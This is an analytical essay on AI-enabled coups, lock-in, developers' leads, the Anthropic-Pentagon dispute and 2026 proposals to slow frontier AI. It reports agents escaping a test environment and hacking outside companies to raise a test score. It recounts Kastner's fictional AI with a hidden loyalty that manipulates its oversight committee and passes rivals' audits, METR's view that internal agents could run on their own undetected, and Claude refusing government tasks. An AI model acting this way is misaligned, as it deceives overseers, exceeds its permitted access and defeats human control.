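"AI-Enabled Coups" names the leaders of AI developers, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to try. A company head would have the technology first, but a president already commands the army and can claim emergency powers. In one of its scenarios, a head of state secretly attacks the country's own infrastructure, blames a foreign power, invokes emergency powers and eventually dissolves the legislature. The emergencies the Bolsheviks faced, including the revolts of Kaledin and the Czechoslovak Legion, were real.

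Davidson and colleagues think precautions could make the risk very low. They want outside auditors to look for hidden loyalties, developers to share their strongest systems with several independent groups, and armed forces to use AI from more than one supplier. They admit that a powerful leader might remove some of these protections while trying to take over. Armed forces can also spread their purchases only while there are several good suppliers, so a developer that got rid of its rivals would weaken this protection without having to oppose it.

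### Kastner's scenario of a quiet takeover

*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025) is a fictional story about a developer that does this. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it as a variation on its earlier scenario AI 2027, in which AI research speeds up enormously during 2027. Kastner drew heavily on the coup report, so the story is not independent support for it.

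The story assumes that the developer, OpenBrain, can give its AI any aims, but that nobody else can reliably check what they are. Kastner acknowledges some tension between these assumptions, since a company that can't check its AI's aims can't be sure it has set them correctly. In the story, OpenBrain also has a commanding lead and a chief executive who wants power.

By July 2027 AI systems do most of OpenBrain's research. The chief executive expects the government to nationalise the company or regulate it out of existence, and believes, partly sincerely, that the future would be better in his own hands. In August he secretly has the company's AI made loyal to him. The president then sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company representatives to run OpenBrain, and the chief executive loses his special access. The change comes too late, because the AI the committee supervises is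 already loyal to him and trains its successor to be loyal to him too.

OpenBrain is three to six months ahead of its American rivals, but those rivals' AI systems could still expose the secret. Early in 2028 the Oversight Committee, under the AI's influence, asks the government to put all American computing power into a single project. The president uses the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law for directing private industry in the national interest, to give OpenBrain its rivals' computers.

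| When | Who loses influence | How | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2027 | The company's own overseers | The chief executive has the AI's training altered behind their backs | A confidential security investigation |
| Late 2027 | Ambitious members of the Oversight Committee | The AI talks them out of seeking more power | The risks to themselves, which it exaggerates |
| Early 2028 | Rival American developers | The government effectively closes their projects | A national security lead over China, in what it may call an equal partnership |
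| Early 2028 | Rival company heads who suspect OpenBrain | The AI passes the tests they demand | They look envious, and the race with China is too close to give up the best AI |
| After the 2028 election | Presidential advisers | The chief executive gradually has them replaced | None that Kastner describes |

By the end of 2028, a politician with close ties to the chief executive has won the presidency, and the AI has spread through the economy, the government and weapons design. Without staging an open coup, the chief executive becomes an adviser who makes all the important decisions while the president keeps the title.

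OpenBrain's rivals lose their independence when the lawful government issues an order under an existing law, for a reason that is largely true. In the story, China really is close behind, and a single project might be more secure. The officials are right about the danger but mistaken about who will control the project, so checking whether the emergency was real would not have protected the other developers.

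The coalition model of Acemoglu and colleagues explains why the Oversight Committee doesn't stop him. In that model, weak members can protect themselves only because they know how much power everyone has. The committee's members can count votes, but control depends on whom the AI obeys, and they cannot see that. The heads of the merged companies even believe they share control.

The story includes little about the courts or Congress. Large companies would presumably fight an order to hand over their computers, and a president might not want to make one executive so powerful. Kastner suggests OpenBrain could instead outbid everyone for new chips and use the profits from better AI to buy still more. That would take longer but need no order from the president.

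The project team's guesses for the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator range from 2 to 20 per cent, assuming that AI itself does not take over. The team had no record of similar events to work from. A commenter on the version on the forum LessWrong doubted, with low confidence, that subtle manipulation of politics and social media could raise the odds more than tenfold. Odds of one in a thousand would then rise to at most one in a hundred, which is still unlikely. This objection depends on the starting odds, which nobody has a good way to estimate.

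The assumption that developers can give AI the aims they choose also looks doubtful. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start running on their own without anyone knowing. Kastner points out that an AI loyal to its owner would look the same from outside as one that is only using him, and hopes this will deter some people.

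Founders of AI companies have worried about this outcome for years. In an email released in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that one goal of the company was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that he shared the fear that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind might create one. The founders responded to this fear by starting OpenAI as a competitor. Having a competitor probably makes it harder for any one company to dominate, but it also gave each company a reason to try to be first.

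### The argument for lock-in

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) had earlier argued that such control could last. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that AGI would make it possible to build an institution that pursued almost any chosen aims for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They focus mainly on whether such an institution is possible, and say much less about how likely anyone is to build one.

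The institution would first have to preserve its original purpose. Writing is a poor way to preserve someone's wishes, because nobody can ask the Bible's writers about technologies they never saw. An AI that had spent years learning a ruler's views could go on answering new questions after the ruler's death. Storing several copies of the AI would protect it from damage. If each stored copy of a digit has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, a majority vote among three copies cuts the chance of an error to about 3 in 10,000, and a vote among five cuts it to about 1 in 100,000. These figures assume that the copies fail independently, so the institution would keep them in different places.

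The institution would then need staff who kept to its original aims. AI systems might change as they learned, but the institution could restart an unchanged copy for any important decision, or have many slightly different copies vote. If these measures failed, it could forbid any kind of thinking that changed their aims, even if that meant ending philosophy or the development of new technology.

Finally, the developer would have to stop anyone from overthrowing it. Finnveden and colleagues assume it already dominates the world militarily and economically, and could make loyal AI systems that far outnumbered everyone else. It could then carry out enough surveillance to keep others from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a comparable power or escaping into space.

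They support this by looking at why governments have fallen. Some fell to rebellions that their own soldiers and officials started or chose not to stop. AI that replaced those people would remove this danger, as MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue. A rebellion can occasionally succeed even when the security forces stay loyal, but this becomes very hard if the rulers are strong enough.

The evidence is mixed on how much a ruler's death limits a dictatorship. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged, evidently because most lose office for other reasons. But the economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Gorbachev's reforms fit his view, since they depended on a new leader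 who disagreed with his predecessors. Preserving a ruler's aims would probably do little to prolong a weak dictatorship, but it could matter a great deal to one that had already dealt with coups and invasions.

A ruling group would not have to decide at the start to make its control permanent. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it might at first secure only a few decades of stability, then extend them as the technology improved and the group became surer of what it wanted. There might be no single moment when lock-in happened, so it could be hard to recognize. The Bolsheviks' opponents had a similar difficulty with measures that looked temporary.

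### Outside shocks, errors and rival states

Natural disasters are the easiest objection to answer. An eruption or asteroid large enough to threaten civilisation would do so mainly by blocking sunlight for a few years, and a prepared AI institution could use other sources of energy. This answer is less convincing for dangers nobody has thought of. Finnveden and colleagues make an exception for alien civilisations, and are much more confident about millions of years on Earth than about trillions. They put the chance that trillions of years is possible at 20 per cent or more.

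Errors shared by every copy are harder to correct than random ones, because copies with the same flaw would all vote the same way. Finnveden and colleagues propose comparing systems with different experiences to find such flaws, but admit that they cannot rule out every way in which an AI's aims might drift. The ruler may also have been wrong. Luxemburg warned the Bolsheviks that a government without free public life could not discover its own mistakes, and an institution that perfectly preserved its founder's opinions would preserve his mistakes too. It could survive them only if it had enough resources to withstand them and no competitors to exploit them.

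Rival states are the most serious problem for the argument that an AI dictatorship could last. Romania's invasion ended communist rule in Hungary in 1919, and an AI dictatorship might fall in the same way. A government with strong foreign enemies could not stop technological progress to protect its aims, because those enemies would overtake it. Davidson and colleagues reply that very fast AI progress might give one country such an advantage that whoever seized power there could control the rest of the world. In Kastner's more cautious story, China keeps its own, weaker AI, and the two sides negotiate over how to divide Earth and space.

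A ruler in that position would not be locked in for a trillion years, but a regime that lasted only two centuries would still outlive everyone it had shut out of power. Foreign competition does not help the opposition at home unless a foreign power intervenes, and nuclear weapons make intervention very dangerous.

### The size of developers' leads in late 2026

Kastner's story and the strongest version of the lock-in argument both depend on someone being far ahead. Davidson and colleagues think a coup is possible even with several similarly capable developers, but significantly more likely with one.

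In December 2026, no developer had a commanding lead in publicly available models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were close together, and open-weight models were only months behind. According to Davidson and colleagues, only these three developers had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, as of April 2025. The researchers expected the number of frontier developers to shrink, but the same three were still at the top twenty months later.

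Even a sudden jump by one company did not produce a clear lead. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, estimated in 2026 that Anthropic had made about half a year's progress in two months. If its rivals had kept to the usual pace, it would have gained four months on them, which is within the range of OpenBrain's lead in Kastner's story. The close ranking in December suggests that the estimate was too high or the others caught up.

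Public rankings leave out the developers' internal models, though. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic's progress has sped up when its internal models are counted, but that someone looking only at its public models could argue it had not, apart from one jump with Mythos.

METR reached the same conclusion after spending eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to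 AI's help with the research, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year.

The speed-up in the researchers' own work must be larger than that. Cotra (2026), who works for METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates how much larger in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve through better methods and more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that these matter equally, so that progress in methods depends on the square root of each. Labour would then have to increase four to nine times, the square of two to three. Good ideas also get harder to find, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times.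 Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about twelve times, but Cotra's calculation depends heavily on the assumption that labour and computing power matter equally.

METR compared Anthropic with its own past, not with its competitors, so a faster pace doesn't by itself mean a bigger lead. If every developer had doubled its speed, their order would be the same. The estimated speedup falls from about 2 times to 1.4 times when other developers' models are included. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR offered two explanations, both about measurement. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. The difference between the estimates therefore isn't clear evidence that Anthropic was pulling away.

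Faster progress would still make any existing lead more valuable. If the pace doubled, a three-month lead would represent six months of progress at the old pace. Small differences in speed would also add up. If one developer moved at twice the old pace and its closest rival at one and a half times, the gap would grow each year by half a year of progress at the old pace. The close ranking in December 2026 is therefore good evidence that nobody was far ahead in released models, but weak evidence about 2027 or 2028.

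Outsiders might not notice when one developer gained a decisive lead. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. That is a normal commercial reason, but it suggests that Anthropic believed it knew useful things its rivals did not. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall pace, not on what it had observed from current models.

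Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR could look at Anthropic's data because the company had invited it. A company planning what Kastner describes would presumably not send such an invitation.

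## Pressure on opponents in the AI industry, 2025–2026

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic let the military use its AI model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. The same law is used to force the merger in Kastner's story. Hegseth also threatened to declare the company a risk to national security, and three days later he announced that he was doing so.

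The harshest measure against an opponent in the AI industry so far has come from a government and targeted a leading developer. Developers and their investors have also put pressure on critics, by spending on elections and demanding documents from nonprofits, but they had much weaker tools.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms always prohibited the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose a target and fire by itself. That autumn the department asked for a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two.

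Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of the lawsuits that followed, describes the negotiations in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to choose targets, and that existing surveillance law did not address what AI made possible. He and Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, exchanged emails and draft contracts for three months. The emails were polite, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. Amodei refused in a public statement on the 26th.

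On the 27th President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some of them six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. Hegseth then announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. On 3 March he formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. Officials more often use that label for companies they suspect of ties to hostile governments (Croxton 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). OpenAI announced its own deal with the department around the time of the break.

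### The government's argument

The government's main concern was control. In its view, elected leaders and their commanders should decide how to fight within the law, and a supplier should not add conditions. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". According to Michael, the company's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the restrictions, which might have meant a commander telephoning a supplier during an operation.

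Officials also doubted that Claude would do what they asked. Anthropic trains its own principles into the model, so Claude might still follow a restriction that had been removed from the contract. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the appeals ruling in the second lawsuit, notes that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. Government lawyers argued in March that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour before or during a military operation if it saw fit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. Michael added that nobody could see inside the model well enough to rule out hidden biases.

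Michael said Anthropic's conduct had turned a manageable risk into an unacceptable one. An executive at the company had questioned the use of Claude in an ongoing military operation, which left the department unsure whether it could depend on the model. Michael also accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for publicity and becoming hostile in the press.

The government denied that it was punishing Anthropic for its opinions. The company had campaigned for AI safety for years while winning government work, and officials said they would have seen the same risk if it had refused their terms without public comment. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends this position for the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to an essential supplier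 keeping control over lawful military uses of its product.

This is a good argument for buying AI from another supplier, since few people would want a company's executives to decide which lawful orders an army can carry out. But it does not explain why a firm that sells boots to the army should have to stop using Claude for its accounting. The threat to invoke the Defense Production Act is also awkward for the government, because the Act would have forced a company suspected of sabotage to keep supplying the military.

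### The two court rulings

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts on 9 March.

| | District court, California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August, by Judge Lin | 25 September, by two votes to one |
| Measures at issue | Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors, and the designation under a defence procurement law | Exclusion from the department's supply chain under a 2018 law |
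| Whose sabotage the law covers | That of "an adversary" | That of "any person" |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one beforehand | A prompt chance afterwards was enough |
| Result | Anthropic won on most claims | The exclusion stands |

Lin found little evidence of a security risk. Anthropic had shown that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the department had installed it, and the government did not dispute this. The department also tested each new version before using it. Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might secretly sabotage a future version, but they conceded that its technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote,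 "I think we are very close here." Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic.

The appeals judges were more willing to defer to the department. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, then found "ample support" for the department's view of the risk.

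On free speech, Katsas relied on the timing, in a passage that Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces. After Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons, the department kept negotiating, and it acted only after his final refusal. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented because she thought the 2018 law did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not decide the free speech question.

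The dates fit both explanations, because Amodei refused the contract and criticised the government's demand in the same public statement. The best evidence for Katsas's explanation is that the department had tolerated Anthropic's campaigning for years. Michael's email and the language of the announcements support Lin's explanation. Trump, for example, called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", which has little to do with whether its software is reliable.

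The appeals ruling could also affect other companies. CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors can no longer be sure what counts as a supply-chain risk. Katsas relied on a dictionary for key points in his reading of the law, but Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that Congress's own words suggest it had different threats in mind.

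On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take it, because the court has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the department can keep Claude out of its supply chain. The appeals ruling did not overturn Lin's decision, which concerned a different law and the wider bans.

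The measures did some damage before Lin first blocked them on 26 March. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of bans would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, but in April the appeals judges described the danger as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Investors apparently agreed, since the company's valuation rose during the dispute.

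Whether this was suppression is disputed, and two courts have disagreed about the government's motive. Only the government had coercive power. Its refusal to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms was ordinary contracting, but Hegseth's order to every military contractor looks much more like punishment. Unlike the Mensheviks after 1918, Anthropic could go to independent judges, and it won one of its two cases.

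### Election spending

Leading the Future, the AI industry's largest super PAC, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The group's main backers were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It says it wants one national policy on AI, arguing that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies and help China. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the aim of such groups more critically, as blocking state rules and punishing the lawmakers who propose them.

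Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, had written a bill on frontier AI safety and was running in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a rival network that supports candidates who favour AI regulation.

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million (about 42 per cent) to support or oppose Bores. These figures come from Sledge's analysis of campaign finance records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), which Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises. Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June. Both sides spent money on the race, so it is hard to say how much the attacks contributed to his defeat. Bores said the money had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

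No single seat in Congress is worth that much to the AI industry, so Leading the Future was probably also trying to warn other legislators. A state lawmaker who watched the race might decide that writing an AI bill was not worth the trouble, and nobody would ever know. But the attacks also made Bores much better known than most state legislators, which could encourage others to write AI bills.

Leading the Future was more cautious in the general election. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on those races, although its network had recently reported $34 million in cash. Only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races. Sledge links the change to a backlash against AI in both parties. Leading the Future also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group says this broke disclosure rules. If so, that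 is more serious than the amount spent, because voters can't discount an advertisement when they don't know who paid for it.

In November, the AI super PACs lost their largest general election bet, in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they backed also lost, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but it had an obvious interest in saying so, and the Democrats did well that day for many reasons besides AI.

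This was ordinary political conflict with unusually large sums of money. Neither network could compel anyone, and voters decided the elections. But the best-funded opponents of Leading the Future also had money from a developer. A candidate who wanted rules that both OpenAI's backers and Anthropic disliked might find it much harder to answer a campaign like the one against Bores.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

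A subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or give evidence. In an American civil case, a party's lawyers can usually issue one without asking a judge, but a court can punish anyone who ignores it. A company in a lawsuit can therefore use some of the state's power against people who are not part of the case.

In 2025, OpenAI's lawyers sent subpoenas to nonprofits that had criticised the company. At the time, Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, was suing to stop it from becoming a more conventional for-profit company. NBC News counted at least seven of the subpoenaed nonprofits that October.

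Nathan Calvin is the general counsel of Encode, a small group that had campaigned for California's law on frontier AI safety. He wrote on the social network X on 10 October that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home at dinner time in August to serve a subpoena. OpenAI wanted his private messages about the bill with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Calvin thought the company was using Musk's lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate critics and to suggest that Musk was behind them all. He said he had refused to hand over the documents and that Musk did not fund Encode.

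OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied the same day. He pointed out that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's position in the lawsuit, and said it had not fully disclosed its funding sources. OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind the group. He also said subpoenas are a normal part of litigation and that deputies often deliver them.

Kwon's explanation is partly reasonable. Musk owned a rival AI developer, and if he had secretly funded nonprofits to support his lawsuit, OpenAI would have been entitled to find out. But finding out who funds someone does not require their messages to legislators about a safety bill. The explanation is also weaker for the Midas Project, a tiny watchdog group that had taken no part in Musk's case. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said that OpenAI asked for a list of everyone the group had spoken to about the company's restructuring,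 including journalists and congressional offices. Some people at OpenAI were also uncomfortable. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

If OpenAI meant the subpoenas to silence anyone, they achieved little. California's governor signed the safety law in September 2025, and Encode and the Midas Project continued to criticise the company. But a group with three or four employees can spend weeks answering one demand for documents, and Johnston said that insurers afterwards refused to cover his organisation. People who had spoken to the groups in confidence also had reason to be more careful.

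OpenAI's motive is disputed. It used an ordinary legal procedure, and the recipients could object and ask a judge to narrow the demands. The power to enforce the demands belonged to the courts, but OpenAI chose who received them and could afford lawyers far more easily than its critics could. The demands for messages about legislation look like an attempt to intimidate, but the questions about funding do not.

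### What opponents can still do

Critics of the developers can also go to court. On 12 November 2026 the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

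In the lawsuit, the nonprofits are asking for a court order that would stop the developers' work. Judges rarely stop a whole industry's research, and the companies will probably argue that such a decision belongs to Congress. By suing, the nonprofits have also exposed themselves to demands for documents much like those OpenAI sent in 2025, this time as parties to the case. But they can request the companies' internal documents in return, which might be useful even if the court refuses to halt anything. This is again ordinary political conflict, although here the critics are the ones asking for coercive power.

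In early 2026 Holly Elmore's group PauseAI US demanded that California's attorney general investigate OpenAI under the new safety law, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*. Elmore thought the company had released a coding model without the safeguards its own published standards required. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, even though their employers stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion.

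On 18 November the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The centre is a nonprofit best known for a one-sentence warning about the risk of extinction from AI, which Amodei signed in 2023. The new statement's signers accuse Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also criticise the company for its decision in February 2026, the same month it refused Hegseth's terms, to drop its unilateral commitments to pause development. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) lists the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker among the signers, some of whom want AI to advance faster.

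People with such different views may have signed for different reasons, so the statement is better evidence that they distrust Anthropic than that they agree on what the company should do. It is ordinary criticism, and neither side could coerce the other. The centre had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public about three weeks before the statement appeared, so the organisers could hope to influence investors even if the company ignored them.

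## The 2026 proposals to slow and license frontier AI

On 30 November 2026, twelve days after the Center for AI Safety published its statement against Anthropic, Dario Amodei asked Congress to slow down the whole industry, including his own company. He believes AI is improving faster than developers can learn to control it. This is an emergency justification, a claim that a danger is so great and immediate that ordinary rules must be suspended for a time. The rules at stake are modest compared with those the Bolsheviks suspended. They are mainly a company's freedom to train a model without permission, and perhaps the competition laws that stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. But several of the dangers the Bolsheviks cited were also real, so showing that AI is dangerous does not settle who should have the power to restrain it.

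### From the July letter to the November plan

On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had broken out of a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to score higher on a test of hacking skills. OpenAI paused its model training, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

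A week later, employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and other developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development "if it ever becomes necessary", as Nolan (2026) put it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. By early August the letter had 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Willison (2026).

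The signers did not yet ask for a slowdown. OpenAI endorsed the letter just as cautiously, saying that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the tools should come first, because if companies and governments don't prepare, they will either fail to coordinate when they need to or have to use much worse methods. The Bolsheviks wrote most of their emergency rules during an emergency, when they already knew who their opponents were, which is a good reason to write such rules early.

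By September, Amodei thought it was time to slow frontier AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within six to twelve months, a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet. He proposed that each developer admit outside evaluators, that developers in democracies agree on safety standards and a pace, and that governments then seek an understanding with China.

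The essay appeared on 12 September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman agreed with Amodei, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the general direction. On 29 September the developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves.

Amodei's second essay turned the idea into an outline for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, names five elements, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives the details:

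- Developers would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or started using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine each model for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, and could also block training or internal use.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
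- A much stronger new model could not help build its successors until a waiting period had passed. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
- The law would limit how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

Anthropic has adopted weaker versions of some of these proposals. It has brought in embedded evaluators, and it will wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company has also paused model launches, and that Amodei says no security incident prompted the delay.

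### The case for a slower pace

The best argument for a law is that a developer who slows down alone mostly hurts itself. Suppose two developers would both rather slow down together than race. If only one slows down, it loses customers and perhaps its lead. Each does better by racing whatever the other chooses, so both race. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A law that slows both developers solves it, but a voluntary accord may not, because, as Amodei puts it, "all it takes is the defection of one company". His company's 14-day wait is about a fifth as long as the one he wants the law to require, presumably because its rivals are not waiting at all.

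The extra time would also be more useful now than a few years ago. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models then were too weak to deceive anyone or attack a computer network, so researchers could not have learned much from them about preventing either. Current models do these things in ways that researchers can study. He believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

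But a wait of 60 to 90 days would provide far less than that. Even if all its research stopped during each wait, a developer would lose a year only after four to six of them, and it could keep using its older models in the meantime. Most of the extra time would have to come from the general limit on progress, the vaguest part of the plan.

The plan would also make it harder for a company's leaders to give its AI a hidden loyalty, as in Kastner's story. Amodei wants evaluators to examine the training process, where they would have the best chance of catching such a loyalty, as well as the finished model. A waiting period would give them time to look before the model trained anything else.

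The developers probably did not invent the danger. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes reporting that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees think their companies' strongest internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones. These employees have little reason to make this up, because their wealth depends on the models.

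However, Amodei opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly because of a second danger, that authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Together, the two dangers imply that the American companies now in the lead should stay there but move somewhat more slowly. This conclusion may be correct, but it is also what a leading American company would want.

### Regulatory capture and open science

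David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the November plan "regulatory capture". The term means that an industry, or its biggest firms, gets the government to write rules that mainly serve them. Sacks argues that risk assessments, audits and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially when they sell a single family of models. He says the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are now building.

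Fixed compliance costs do take a larger share of a smaller company's budget. If compliance cost $20 million a year, an invented figure, it would take 0.2 per cent of a $10 billion budget and 20 per cent of a $100 million one. How much this matters depends on who has to comply. Amodei's outline is about frontier models, and a business adapting a small model for its own use does not build those. The outline could seriously hurt the few companies that are large enough to approach the frontier but much poorer than the leaders, and any new competitor would have to come from among them.

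VandeHei and Allen report safety advocates' reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially when anyone can download them and remove the safeguards. This is true, but it partly supports Sacks's point, because if the rules must cover small models to work, small developers will have to pay to comply.

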